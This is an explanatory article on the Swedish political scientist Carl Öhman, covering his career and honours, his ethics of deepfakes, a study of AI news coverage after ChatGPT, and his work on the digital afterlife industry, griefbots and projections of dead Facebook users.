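# Carl Öhman: career and work on the data of the dead and on artificial intelligence

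## From Uppsala to Oxford and back: Öhman's career

Carl Öhman is a Swedish political scientist at Uppsala University who writes on the politics and ethics of digital technology. He became known for asking what should happen to digital remains, the data that a person leaves online at death, such as profiles, messages and photographs. His book *The Afterlife of Data* (2024) discusses that question for general readers. He has since turned to artificial intelligence, and in *Gods of Data* he applies the philosophical critique of religion to it. He has also written, though less, on deepfakes, which are synthetic images, videos or voice recordings that convincingly depict real people. On his page at the Young Academy of Sweden, Öhman says his research focuses particularly on "time, memory, and the authority of the past". His deepfake studies fit that description only loosely and owe more to his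 first training, in sociology.

### Education and posts

Öhman took a double-major bachelor's degree in sociology and comparative literature at Uppsala between 2013 and 2015. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Carl Öhman*, during those years he studied the political economy of Twitter hashtags and how social media users present their lives.

In October 2015 he moved to the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford's department for the social study of the internet, for a one-year master's degree. His thesis, "The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information", was about the digital afterlife industry, the firms that earn money from digital remains. It won the institute's thesis prize for 2016. In Sutcliffe's (2016) announcement, *Congratulations to Carl Öhman*, Öhman's supervisor, Luciano Floridi, credited him with coining the industry's name, and Öhman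 thanked Floridi for urging him to pursue "this rather unusual thesis project". Only Öhman's CV reports that the thesis received the highest score the institute had ever recorded.

Floridi, an Italian philosopher who works on the philosophy and ethics of information, later supervised Öhman's doctorate, which Öhman began in October 2017 and finished in the autumn of 2020. They also co-wrote Öhman's first papers on the afterlife industry. A Swedish foundation named after the industrialist Marcus Wallenberg, which supports education for international business, gave Öhman a research grant. In his CV, Öhman lists three Marcus Wallenberg stipends of 300,000 kronor in 2015, 300,000 in 2017 and 600,000 in 2018.

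At Oxford he belonged to the Digital Ethics Lab, Floridi's research group on moral problems raised by digital technology; Internet Policy Review's author page *Carl Öhman* lists him as a member. He edited the lab's 2018 yearbook with David Watson, a fellow doctoral student who worked on the foundations of machine learning. Watson became his most important partner on quantitative questions. Together they projected the number of dead users on Facebook, and Öhman was still thanking him for help with statistical code in 2025. Other co-authors from the Oxford years include Nikita Aggarwal, with whom he examined what would happen if Facebook collapsed, and Robert Gorwa, who joined him and Floridi for a short study of automated prayer accounts on Twitter.

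Öhman returned to Uppsala in 2021, first as a junior lecturer in the Department of Informatics and Media and later that year as a member of the Department of Government. Sources differ on his title there. *Carl Öhman*, a 2025 speaker page from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists him as an assistant professor, while *Carl Öhman*, Berlin Science Week's 2026 profile of him as an advisory board member, lists him as an associate professor. Both can be correct, because one title can refer to his post and the other to his academic qualification. In his CV, Öhman gives his post as *biträdande universitetslektor*, which he translates as assistant professor, and reports that he became a docent in political science in 2024. Docent is a Swedish academic title, rather than a post, that certifies research and teaching competence above the doctorate. English speakers often translate it as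 associate professor, the title Uppsala University now uses for him.

### Honours and science policy

Öhman won the first of his larger awards in 2020, when Scopus, Elsevier's citation database, named him the United Kingdom's leading early-career researcher in the arts and humanities. According to his CV, a jury chose among the five most cited early-career scholars in each field. In 2025 he received Uppsala University's Oscar Prize for young researchers, worth 70,000 kronor, and won the Swedish Research Grand Prix, a national contest in which 25 researchers each present their work in under four minutes.

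Öhman won the Hans L. Zetterberg Prize in 2026. The 100,000-kronor prize goes to a young researcher whose work "has shifted the forefront of research" (Uppsala University, *The Zetterberg Prize 2026 goes to Carl Öhman*, 2026). The university cited his research at the intersection of artificial intelligence, digital ethics, political theory and memory studies, and scheduled the award for 22 October. His honours differ as evidence of his standing. Two come from his own university, and the Grand Prix rewards communicating research at least as much as the research itself. The Scopus award most directly reflects how often other scholars had cited him, and he won it before he had written anything on AI as the authority of the past.

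Öhman has also been active in the politics of science. According to his CV, he started a petition on research ethics in 2023, collected more than 2,500 signatures and delivered them in person to the minister of education. He belongs to the Young Academy of Sweden, which lists him as a member in its annual report for 2026 but not in the one for 2025. He has described the academy as a place to discuss the conditions of science, and complained that discussion of what counts as good scientific practice usually stays in seminars and doesn't reach the politicians who decide on it.

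### Two projects at Uppsala

Öhman leads two research projects. One, on AI and political communication, runs from 2021 to 2026 and includes two doctoral students and two researchers. WASP-HS funds the project, according to TIM press' author page *Carl Öhman*. WASP-HS is the humanities and social science branch of a large Swedish AI research programme backed by the Wallenberg foundations.

The Swedish Research Council pays for the other project, which concerns democracy under information warfare. Uppsala University's *Democratic Resilience in an Age of Information Warfare* lists a period of 2024 to 2027 and a budget of 4,495,000 kronor, while Öhman's CV lists 5,000,000 kronor and an end date of 2028. The project assumes that a democracy needs both free elections and a public conversation in which citizens can form their own opinions, and that disinformation attacks this conversation. Much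 has been written about making societies "resilient" to such attacks. The project examines what people assume when they use that word and tries to define it better.

### The ethics of deepfakes

Öhman's first paper on deepfakes appeared in 2019, while he was still a doctoral student. It concerns pornography made by placing a person's face on an actor's body without that person's permission. In an interview with Malbas (2019), *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma*, he explained why he thought the usual objection, that such videos damage a person's reputation, was too weak. By that reasoning, a video that nobody else ever sees is harmless. Öhman held that most people would still feel that making the video was wrong, even if it were in an app that only one user could open, with a fingerprint.

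The trouble is to say why. He called the problem the pervert's dilemma, and it consists of three claims that look plausible one by one and cannot all be true:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without consent is normally not wrong.
3. If nobody else can ever see the deepfake or learn of it, no morally relevant difference separates it from the fantasy.

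To resolve the problem, Öhman uses the method of levels of abstraction, which Floridi had adapted from computer science. Under this method, whether two things are the same depends on which of their features one compares, and the purpose of the question determines which features count. Öhman finds no moral difference between one man's hidden video and another's fantasy, but he does find one between the two practices as they exist in society. Men make most deepfake pornography, for other men, using the faces of women who have not agreed to it, and Öhman argues that the practice as a whole helps to keep women in an inferior position. He compares it to hate crime, which injures both the victim and the victim's group. Fantasy as such does no comparable damage, because it is not a practice of one sex at the expense of the other. He therefore rejects the third claim, but only at the level of society.

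This argument is ingenious, but Öhman grants that the single hidden video, taken by itself, is no worse than a fantasy, and that was the case that first produced the unease. Anyone who thinks the video's maker wrongs the woman it depicts, and not only women in general, will feel that he has identified the wrong victim. The argument also depends on fantasy being much less gendered than deepfake pornography, which Öhman believed but conceded that nobody had yet confirmed statistically.

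Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, describes two other philosophers who locate the wrong closer to the person depicted. Garry Young holds that a deepfake, unlike a thought, is the kind of thing that can become public, even if it never does. He therefore has to reject Öhman's stipulation that the video cannot leak. De Ruiter can accept it, because she holds that people have a right to determine their own social identity online and that a deepfake made without consent threatens that right whether or not it circulates.

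Öhman ended the 2019 interview by asking how similar an image must be to a person before they can lay claim to it, if people have a legal right to their own likeness. He took up this question in 2022 in a paper on what he called the identification game. According to Cavedon-Taylor, Öhman considers and rejects two technical tests for whom a deepfake shows. Under the first, a deepfake shows a given person if the software that made it was trained on photographs of that person. Under the second, it shows whomever facial recognition software identifies. The difficulty with the first test is that a program could be trained on pictures of a professional lookalike and produce a video that every viewer takes for the celebrity.

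Öhman proposes looking to viewers, rather than the software, to decide whether a video counts as a video of a particular person. He models the proposal on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell from typed answers whether a machine or a human being is replying. The verdict may change with the reason for asking, just as a hospital turned into a school is the same building to someone looking for the address and a different one to someone looking for a doctor. Öhman considers three reasons in particular, which are humiliation, damage to a reputation, and damage to political life. A crude video might therefore count as a video of a politician when the complaint is humiliation, but not when the complaint is that it misled voters. The proposal doesn't give lawmakers one definition for all purposes, and if Öhman is right, they should not seek one.

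### Whose faces appear in deepfakes

The philosophical papers rested on assumptions about who makes deepfakes and who appears in them. In *Who Are the Targets of Deepfakes?*, a study with WASP-HS funding, Öhman (2025) checked some of these assumptions. Earlier research had concentrated on pornography and political deception, which the big video platforms restrict. He asked who appears in the deepfakes that ordinary users come across on those platforms, and what the videos are for.

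He searched for the word "deepfake" and collected 949 videos from TikTok in March 2023 and 465 from YouTube that August. A single coder then recorded the sex, race, nationality and occupation of each person shown. After he removed news reports, tutorials, cartoons and parodies, 722 TikTok videos and 137 YouTube videos remained.

| | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Male targets | 72% | 89% |
| White targets | 61.5% | 87% |
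| Entertainers | 58% | 75.5% |

Excluding one dance craze that used the face of an unidentified Asian woman would raise the TikTok figure for men further, leaving women as 9% of the targets. In deepfake pornography, by contrast, one industry report from 2023 put the share of female targets at 99%, though Öhman considers its method questionable. The contrast gives some support to his 2019 argument, since it suggests that the pornographic use, rather than the technology in general, singles out women.

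Öhman also concludes that the politicians in deepfakes are mostly authoritarians or populists. This is true on TikTok, where they make up 58% of the politicians, but on YouTube liberals outnumber them 47% to 41%. Öhman warns against drawing inferences from the YouTube group because it is so small.

To find out what the videos were for, he looked closely at a sample. Some recast famous films with other actors and others show off the maker's skill, but most are jokes. In one popular series, the imitated voices of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Barack Obama trade insults over a video game. Öhman interprets such clips using the ideas of the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin, who described medieval carnival as a time when laughter and masks suspended the social order. But he doubts that the laughter threatens anyone. Following Umberto Eco, he separates satire, which attacks the grounds of power, from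 clowning, which only makes the powerful look silly, and he found almost only clowning. He had earlier written of new forms of satire and resistance in *Who are the targets of non-deceptive political deepfakes?*, a conference abstract for a differently designed version of the study.

Videos made to deceive are not usually labelled "deepfake", so the study's search term would miss most of them. Öhman acknowledges that the study therefore cannot show how common deception is. It does show that openly fake videos have a large audience, since those in the sample had more than a billion views in total.

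### How the press wrote about AI after ChatGPT

Igor Ryazanov, a doctoral student in computer science at Umeå University whom Öhman co-supervises, led a study comparing news coverage of AI in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund 2024). Earlier studies had relied heavily on the *New York Times* and similar papers. The researchers instead used 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*, and collected 5,846 articles with 49,120 sentences that mention AI.

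A program then labelled each sentence with semantic frames, which are standard types of situation with roles to fill. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI images contains the frame "warning", with the artists as speaker and the images as topic. Counting frames shows what role AI plays in the sentences, while a simpler count of positive and negative words would show only their mood.

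In their abstract, the three say that coverage rose tenfold, but their monthly averages, 132 articles before the launch and 842 after, show a rise of a little more than sixfold. Even that may be somewhat high, because they gathered the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, though they judged this bias too small to matter.

The tone changed too. The share of articles with at least one frame of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the "warning" frame became three times as frequent. Two people also read 400 of the danger sentences. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Part of the increase came from concrete worries such as fraud and cheating in exams, and part from mentions of unspecified AI risks. Ryazanov and colleagues call the newer coverage more cautious and even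 alarmist. "Cautious" is better supported than "alarmist", because counting frames does not separate exaggerated fear from accurate reporting of a technology that had given people more to worry about.

The share of sentences that treat AI as a thinker or speaker fell from 3.22% to 2.33% after the launch, which a reader might not expect. The explanation is that newspapers had earlier run many pictures of what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like at seventy, and more than a fifth of the humanising sentences from before the launch were of this type. The number of humanising sentences still rose from 190 to 1,011, so a person who read the news at random met them far more often. The two readers agreed on how to classify these sentences only about 60% of the time, and the computer scientist tended to see technical vocabulary where the social scientist saw AI described as having a mind.

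## Why the data of the dead might deserve respect

Öhman studied death online before he studied deepfakes and the press, and he began with its economics. In *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information* (2017), which shares its title with Öhman's master's thesis, he and Floridi complained that research on online mourning tended to overlook the companies on whose platforms people mourn. They defined the digital afterlife industry as firms that produce something for profit and use the digital remains of human beings online in the process. This definition excludes charities, home-made memorial pages, gravestones with screens, projects to prolong biological life, and services for dead pets.

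To map the industry, they listed 57 firms, sorted the firms' 72 products into 14 groups, and merged these into four kinds of service.

| Service | What it does | Example | How it makes money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information management | Passes on or destroys accounts, passwords and files | Capsoole | Sells users the option to pass on more |
| Posthumous messaging | Sends messages that the user prepared before death | Heavenote | Sells premium accounts, typically $10–50 a year across such sites |
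| Online memorials | Gives mourners a page on which to gather | Facebook | Shows advertisements to the mourners |
| Re-creation | Generates new messages in the dead person's manner | Eter9 | Gains value from activity on its network |

### How profit might reshape the dead

The economic argument comes from Karl Marx, who called machines and other products of past work "dead labour". Dead labour earns its owner nothing until living people work with it. Öhman and Floridi apply this to a dead user's profile, which makes money only while the living visit it, write on it or see advertisements around it. The firm that holds the profile therefore has an interest in keeping living users active there and in presenting the dead person in whatever way attracts them most.

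Öhman and Floridi then imagine two competing firms, one displaying the most accurate version of a dead person and the other the most "consumable" version, and they expect the consumable version to sell better. Their best real case is Eter9, a social network where software agents called Niners imitate users who are offline or dead. The Niners seek contact with other users because the network depends on it, so a solitary person's Niner will be more sociable than that person was. Heavenote is a weaker case because it offered paying users ten minutes of video per message instead of 30 seconds, which enlarges a dead person's presence without misrepresenting anyone. Öhman and Floridi concede that Capsoole is unlikely to threaten anybody's dignity.

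All this shows that firms have an incentive, but there is little evidence that they act on it. Öhman and Floridi interpreted the design and advertising of a few sites, and did not compare any dead person with the version a firm displayed. Their own comparison with tombstones weakens the case, because families who put photographs on them prefer happy pictures to pictures from the last illness, without any profit motive. They would probably flatter the dead on a charity's website too. Firms also have a reason to be accurate, since a widow who knew her husband well may cancel her subscription to a chatbot that doesn't sound like him.

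According to Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression* (2025), the content moderation in today's language models could water down a dead person's opinions, and the dead cannot object. The 2017 argument did not cover this source of distortion.

### The informational corpse

The ethical half of the argument depends on Floridi's theory of identity, because even a proven distortion wouldn't wrong the dead if their data were merely things they had left behind. Floridi holds that information makes people who they are, including their memories, biometric data and search histories. In his view, personal data are "ours" in the way our body is, not the way our car is, so altering them without permission is closer to attacking the person than to stealing from them.

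This lets Öhman and Floridi set ownership aside. A dead man owns nothing, so nobody can cheat him of his share of the profits, but people can still mistreat his corpse. They claim that people can mistreat his data too. They describe photographs from an open-coffin funeral in which the photographer had used a Snapchat filter to swap faces with the dead person. Somebody had also added a dog's nose and ears. Nobody had touched the body, but the pictures are repellent in much the same way as putting a dog's nose on the body would be.

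A year later, in *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry*, a short article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Öhman and Floridi called digital remains an "informational corpse" and asked which existing rules govern the commercial use of corpses. They pointed to the rules for archaeological and medical museums. Old bones, like old profiles, often have no clear owner, and museums display them to the living. Many have no known descendants, so respect for them can't depend on grieving relatives. Yet according to the 2017 paper, most people would object if a museum put a Santa hat on Ötzi the Iceman to draw visitors at Christmas.

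The International Council of Museums has a code of ethics under which museums must handle human remains in accordance with human dignity. When museums sell replicas, they must respect the "intrinsic value" of the original. Öhman and Floridi infer that a firm may not use digital remains solely as a means to profit. It should, for example, prevent hate speech and refrain from exploiting memorial profiles commercially. Re-creation services worry them most, and here they propose three minimum requirements, which either regulators or the industry itself could impose:

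1. The firm tells users how it may display their data after they die.
2. The firm does not depict users in a way radically different from the bot they signed up for.
3. Users upload only data that belong to them personally, so nobody makes a bot out of a dead relative or friend.

Suppose a woman has ten years of text messages from her dead father, and a firm offers to build a chatbot from them for a monthly fee. Under these rules as written, the firm must turn her away, whatever her reasons and even if her father left a letter giving his permission. That is stricter than the argument requires, because in 2017 Öhman and Floridi said only that nobody may trade or alter a corpse without the explicit consent of the person whose body it was.

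Suppose the father uploaded the messages himself while he was alive. The firm had to explain to him beforehand how the bot would present him, and it has to keep the bot close to the one he approved. Five years after his death, the firm switches to a newer language model, and the bot becomes wittier and does more to keep his daughter talking. Öhman and Floridi predicted such drift, and their rule forbids it if the change is radical. They don't say how much change counts as radical or who should judge, now that the only person who approved the original is dead. The fee is probably acceptable, because they object to using remains *solely* for profit, and museums sell tickets too. Advertisements in the father's voice would be much harder to defend.

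### Can anyone wrong the dead?

The standard challenge comes from Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who told people to throw his corpse over the city wall for the dogs, since he would not be around to care. *Will the photo of your lost loved one be replaced* (2024), The Spectator's review of Öhman's 2024 book, opens with him. If Diogenes was right, an informational corpse needs no protection for its own sake.

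Öhman and Floridi reply that dignity does not depend on awareness. A firm that secretly reads a woman's messages wrongs her even if she never finds out. But the woman exists, and Diogenes' point was that after death he would not. Öhman tries to answer this objection in the book, where he defines a person as "the narrative object that we refer to when speaking of someone" in the third person. The self that produced the narrative ends at death, but the person in this sense survives and can still be wronged.

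The reply is consistent, but it depends entirely on the definition. Sherlock Holmes is a narrative object too, and nobody can wrong him. Öhman could answer that no self ever produced Holmes. But then the narrative gets its moral weight from a self that has vanished, and Diogenes doubted that a vanished self has any claims on us. The discomfort about Ötzi doesn't settle the matter either, since people may protect mummies because of the kind of society they want to live in. *Beyond the Data*, 421's review of the book's 2026 Spanish edition, finds the step from digital remains to human dignity perhaps excessive, but agrees that the data belong with privacy and identity and not with property.

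Harm to the living could justify similar rules, but only in some cases. Dakota Digital Academy describes a father who received an alert about a new Character.AI chatbot profile with the name and picture of his daughter, whom her boyfriend had murdered 18 years earlier. He felt violated, and that injury alone may be enough to justify a ban on such bots. But a ban on those grounds would do nothing for people who leave no relatives, and it would permit anything the family agreed to.

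### Body, property and the wishes of the bereaved

The comparison with a body has persuaded some readers who doubt other parts of Öhman's work, including Shilton (2024), who considered it a useful guide for law in *Data, Death, and What Comes Next*, a review for *Science*. One limit of the comparison is that a firm can copy a profile any number of times, although the museum code's rule on replicas partly deals with this. Shared records are a harder problem, because other people wrote half of the father's text conversations, while a corpse is the remains of one person. Öhman and Floridi do not discuss this in either paper, and their rule that users may upload only data that "belongs to them" brings back the language of property that they wanted to avoid. They accept that remains differ in degree, since bank credentials leave much less to distort than the social data of a lifetime, but they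 do not say where on that scale data stop being like a body and become ordinary assets.

Öhman and Floridi argue that firms would have to follow the rules whatever the next of kin want, because the dignity at stake belongs to the dead person and relatives cannot waive it. They do not weigh that dignity against the comfort a bot might bring. The artist Laurie Anderson works with a chatbot that draws on the lyrics, interviews and writings of her late husband, Lou Reed. She insists, according to Inside Higher Ed, that she does not think she is talking to him. Taken literally, the third requirement would forbid a firm from offering her such a bot.

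In the book Öhman doesn't always side with the wishes of the dead either. According to The Spectator's reviewer, his model is Max Brod, who kept the manuscripts that Franz Kafka had wanted destroyed. Brod decided that the interests of "Kafka", the person who survives as information, outweighed those of his dead friend Franz. This is hard to reconcile with the rules of 2018. If Brod may override a written wish for the sake of the informational person, the daughter can argue that a faithful chatbot serves her father's in the same way, and it is hard to see who could contradict her on his behalf.

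### The framework after the arrival of AI chatbots

In 2018 Öhman and Floridi wrote that no technology giant had adopted re-creation. A market for chatbots of the dead has since developed, although the giants have so far held back. The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife* cites a report in *Nature* that more than half a dozen platforms sell them ready-made and that developers say they have millions of users. Meta has obtained a patent on simulating a dead person's social media activity, but the University of Georgia's *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* reports that the company has no plans to use it.

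Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make the most substantial amendment in *Beloved Afterlives*, which builds on both papers. They examined the public web pages and documents of 93 services, including 17 for dead pets, a category Öhman and Floridi had left out. Information about consent or authority was thin for 82 services, as was information about how to object. Information about deletion or export was thin for 77. Shi and DiFranzo looked only at what anyone can read without an account, so some firms may have safeguards that they don't advertise. This limitation matters less when judging whether firms meet their duty to inform users, because a person deciding whether to sign up has little other information.

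Shi and DiFranzo argue that consent given once is not enough, because a firm may later change the model, relatives may inherit the bot, and the bot may draw on records that other people share. They want the authority behind a bot to stay traceable through these changes. Siblings, former partners and others whom the bot affects could ask for notice, review, correction or selective removal, though not all would have an equal veto. This would give the bereaved a standing that they lack under the 2018 rules. It also separates two cases that both break the 2018 rule against bots of other people. Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to make a private bot of his dead partner, while strangers circulated synthetic videos of the Chinese entertainer Qiao Renliang over his family's objections.

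Other recent proposals stay closer to Öhman and Floridi. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) likewise treats a bot as acceptable only if the person consented before death, and *The specter of corporate necromancy* addresses the worry that companies will keep controlling digital versions of the dead. *The hidden influence* proposes a waiting period before any "resurrection" to protect the recently bereaved. Researchers at Aarhus University are studying how griefbots affect mourners to draft guidelines that protect both the mourners and the privacy of the dead.

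Most data protection law does not apply to the dead, as *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025) notes, even though most participants in one earlier study thought that data remain personal after death. Among the laws that Shi and DiFranzo list, California's AB 1836 covers digital replicas of dead people in certain expressive works, and Chinese and European rules require labels or other disclosure for some synthetic media. None of these laws treats data as a corpse, and the industry does not appear to have adopted a code like the museums'.

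### The post-mortal condition

In his doctoral thesis, *The post-mortal condition* (2020), Öhman made this ethical critique part of a larger argument about society. Two of its five studies criticise the commercial and ideological interests that shape digital remains. Two others use statistical models to project how the remains will accumulate over the century, and identify the risks in curating them. The fifth examines what it means for a past person to be present through digital technology. Ideological interests need not involve money. 421's reviewer mentions one of Öhman's examples, an app that keeps posting Islamic prayers in a user's name after the user dies, in the hope of helping them in the afterlife.

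The studies share the idea that the dead are no longer separate from the living. Modern societies put their dead in places that the living had to visit, but phones now keep them within reach all day. Öhman calls this the post-mortal condition, though he does not mean that anyone becomes immortal. He concludes that this concerns everyone, not only mourners, and that technology, regulation and the economy should serve past and future people as well as the living.

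The study of presence is therefore crucial to the thesis. Öhman calls the phenomenon "temporal telepresence". Telepresence ordinarily means being present in a distant place through technology, as in a video call, and "temporal" extends the idea to distance in time. In *TeleAbsence*, Ishii, Pillis and colleagues (2025) extend the idea in a similar way, but they avoid literal copies of the dead and instead design encounters with the traces the dead left.

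The sociologist Walter (2015) argued in *Communication media and the dead* that the presence of the dead in a society depends partly on its media, from speech and stone to photography and the internet. Öhman and Floridi added in 2017 that it also depends on who makes money from those media. It is less clear whether the internet has broken with this history or only continued it. Öhman's many examples of tweeting dead and AI reanimations did not convince Shilton that the dead are "manifestly present" online. If presence means only that their data are easy to reach, Öhman is plainly right, but letters and photographs gave earlier generations some of that access. If he means that the living experience the dead as company, he needs evidence about how ordinary users, and not only the bereaved, respond to them.

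## How many dead users there will be, and who should control their data

The claim that everybody now lives among the dead online is easier to accept if there are very many dead users. Researchers, including Öhman, often said there were, but hardly anyone had tried to count them. In *Are the dead taking over Facebook?* (2019), Öhman and David Watson projected how many Facebook users will die between 2018 and 2100, and in which countries. They counted any account whose owner had died as a dead profile, whether or not anyone had told Facebook.

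### From death rates to dead profiles

For each country, Öhman and Watson needed the number of Facebook users of every age and the share of people of that age who die each year. They took the death rates from United Nations forecasts, which run to 2100 in five-year steps, and fitted smooth curves through them to get a rate for every age and year. The user numbers come from a page where Facebook shows advertisers how many people they can reach. It lists monthly users by country and self-reported age, but only as ranges, such as 15 to 20 million 25-year-olds in India, so Öhman and Watson used the midpoints. Because Facebook puts everyone over 64 in one group, they extended the curve for younger users down to zero at age 100.

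The rest is multiplication. Take an invented country with 1,000,000 users aged 60, and suppose that 1% of its 60-year-olds die that year. Then 10,000 users die, and 990,000 go on to the next year as 61-year-olds. If the death rate at 61 is 1.1%, another 10,890 die and 979,110 reach 62. In general:

*users aged a + 1 next year = users aged a this year × (1 − death rate at age a)*

Öhman and Watson did this for every age, year and country and added up the deaths. The total depends heavily on how many people will join Facebook, which nobody knew, so they worked out two extreme cases.

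In the first scenario, nobody joins after 2018 and users leave only by dying. About 1.4 billion of the 1.43 billion users in the data, or 98%, then die by 2100. The dead outnumber the living in about 50 years, once more than half the users, some 715 million, have died. Any group that stops admitting members will eventually be mostly dead, so this crossing is not very remarkable. The projected number of dead users passes 500 million in 2060 and a billion in 2079.

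In the second case, Facebook keeps growing by 13% a year until everybody in its markets has joined. By 2100, 4.9 billion users would have died, but the dead would not outnumber the living this century because so many living people would have joined. The two groups would become equal in size in the first decades of the next century.

| Share of dead users in 2100 | No new users after 2018 | 13% growth a year |
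|---|---|---|
| Asia | 43.6% | 41.6% |
| Africa | 9.8% | 36.4% |
| Europe | 18.2% | 8.5% |
| North America | 14.8% | 5.8% |
| South America | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Oceania | 1.3% | 0.7% |

In both cases, most of the dead users are non-Western. If the user base grows, Nigeria has the second most, after India, and Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso enter the top ten. Öhman and Watson therefore urged researchers of online death, who had mostly studied North Americans and Europeans, to look at South Asia and Africa.

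They called the first case a floor and the second a ceiling, but these are not strict limits. For the United States, the "ceiling" of 112 million dead users is lower than the "floor" of 116 million, although the difference is well within the model's margin of error. The global floor could be too low because it leaves out people who had already died, users under 18, and apparently many others, since Facebook had passed two billion monthly users in 2017 and the data contain only 1.43 billion. It could also be too high because it assumes that nobody closes an account and that no family deletes one.

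Öhman and Watson also assumed that Facebook users die at the same rate as their compatriots. In poorer countries, people online tend to be richer and better educated, and so live longer, so the model may count too many deaths there. They expected this bias to shrink as more people joined. They also warned that Facebook advises against comparing its user counts with population data, and that a lawsuit had accused the company of inflating those counts. Their margin for the first case, about 11 million either way, covers only the fit of the curves, not these problems.

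The two later applied the method to Instagram and projected that between 767 million and 4.2 billion of its users will die between 2019 and 2100, again depending on growth.

### What became of the conditions

Facebook soon outgrew the first scenario. By April 2020 it had 2.6 billion monthly users, according to *What if Facebook goes down?* (2020), which Öhman wrote with the legal scholar Nikita Aggarwal. It had grown by roughly 10% a year since 2017, much closer to the second scenario than to the first. But the second scenario requires growth of 13% a year until nobody is left to join, and Facebook's share of the population was already falling in the United States and Canada, especially among teenagers. The true total probably lies between the two, as Öhman and Watson expected. The dead should then outnumber the living later than 2070, because each new young user postpones that date.

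Public accounts have tended to drop these conditions, although the University of Oxford's press release, *Digital graveyards*, gave both scenarios correctly. The headline of Greenspan's (2019) *TIME* article, *Dead Facebook Users Will Soon Outnumber Living, Study Says*, gave neither condition. Live Science's *Facebook Will Be Littered with More 'Zombie' Profiles Than Living Ones* put the year 2070 in its headline and explained only in the text that the researchers found both scenarios implausible.

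Some of the confusion also comes from Öhman himself and from publicity for his work. In Uppsala University's 2024 news item *Researcher wants to see shared power over data of deceased*, he says that he and Watson had calculated that the dead would be in the majority in "three to four decades". That means 2064 at the latest, which is earlier than in the scenario where Facebook gains no new users. The description of his talk *The Ethics of Our Digital Afterlives* (2023) predicts both five billion dead profiles by 2100 and a dead majority, but the five billion comes from the growth scenario and the majority from the scenario without growth. Öhman was more careful in 2020, when he told the psychologist Elaine Kasket that the total would approach five billion if Facebook kept growing. She was interviewing him for her podcast episode *Can Social Media Companies Profit off the Data of the Dead?*

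An older estimate may be a better guide to when Facebook will have more dead users than living ones. The Independent's *Facebook will have more dead people than living ones* describes a model by Hachem Sadikki, then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts, who assumed that Facebook's growth would level off and put the date at 2098.

Öhman and Watson considered an exact estimate "almost beside the point", because Facebook will have hundreds of millions of dead users by 2060 in any case. That total is enough to make the profiles a matter of public interest, but Öhman's commercial argument depends as much on the proportion of dead to living users as on the total.

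### Why a firm might delete the dead

A dead user's profile costs money to keep. Storage is fairly cheap, but somebody has to convert old file formats, replace hardware and keep the data in usable order. In return, the firm gets visits from mourners, who may stay on the platform because of the profile, and data it can use to develop new models. Facebook removed advertisements from memorialised profiles, and Öhman and Watson suggest that this can also make commercial sense because it preserves customers' goodwill. But if dead profiles ever cost more than they bring in, a profit-seeking firm will want to delete them. Future historians and descendants have the most to gain from the archive, but they cannot pay for it today.

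How soon this could happen depends on the scenario. If Facebook stops attracting users, revenue from a shrinking minority of living users must pay to maintain the profiles of a growing dead majority. If it continues to grow, there will be far more dead profiles, but billions of living people will also be looking at advertisements, and the company could probably afford to keep the profiles. The financial reason for deleting dead profiles is therefore weaker in the scenario that produces more of them.

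Kasket mentioned a case that supports both sides. In November 2019 Twitter announced that it would remove inactive accounts, including those of dead users. Bereaved users protested, and the company backed down within 24 hours. Customers can evidently protect the dead, as long as the dead have living friends who are customers. This protection may not last. Facebook lets users name a "legacy contact" to look after their profile, but that contact cannot name a successor, so a profile may have nobody to defend it after a generation or two.

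Öhman told Kasket that he expected platforms eventually to charge for preservation, much as cemeteries charge for a grave. He said a five-dollar fee would mean little to most Americans but a lot to people in Mali. In the growth scenario, Mali has 100 million dead users by 2100, almost as many as the United States, so a uniform fee could lead to the deletion of much of Mali's record and very little of the American one. Öhman sees this as a lost opportunity, because phones and platforms now record nearly everyone, whereas in the past mostly rich and powerful men could afford to leave portraits and papers. The selection now comes later, when someone decides whose data is too unimportant to keep.

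He worries just as much about the data that firms keep. Much of the #metoo movement took place on Twitter, and researchers have found it harder to get access to the posts since Elon Musk bought the company. Öhman concludes that Musk "owns the entire #metoo movement". This is an exaggeration, since newspapers, courts and the women themselves also have records. But historians need the posts to study how the movement spread from one user to the next, and they need one company's permission to get them.

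### If the platform fails

Social networks sometimes close. *What if Facebook goes down?* gives the example of Friendster, which lost its users in North America while it was still growing rapidly in South East Asia. Aggarwal and Öhman thought Facebook was highly unlikely to go bankrupt. They thought it more plausible that the company would one day shut its main platform because the profitable users had left, even if people in poorer countries still relied on it. In Laos, for example, Facebook was for many purposes the internet itself.

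They asked who would suffer and distinguished four groups, which can overlap: communities that depend on the platform, its users, people who do not use it or no longer do, and future generations. Users might lose photographs and conversations, or control over data that the company kept. A woman who opens an Instagram account in 2030 could be profiled using data from an old Facebook account that she believes no longer exists.

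Dead users are the most exposed when a company goes bankrupt. The administrators sell what they can, and European law requires them to get living users' consent before selling their personal data. It does not require consent for dead users' data, although some countries, such as Denmark, Spain and Italy, add protection in national law. An enemy could buy a dead person's messages to ruin that person's reputation, or a company could buy them to learn about the person's children, because people's data resemble those of their relatives and friends, somewhat as their genes do.

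The sale price of such an archive is hard to predict. When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collapsed, the highest bid for its business and intellectual property, which Aggarwal and Öhman assume included Facebook users' data, was £1. But they note that buyers have valued customer data much more highly in other insolvencies. A low price would not protect the dead, because nobody would have a commercial reason to keep an archive that nobody wants to buy.

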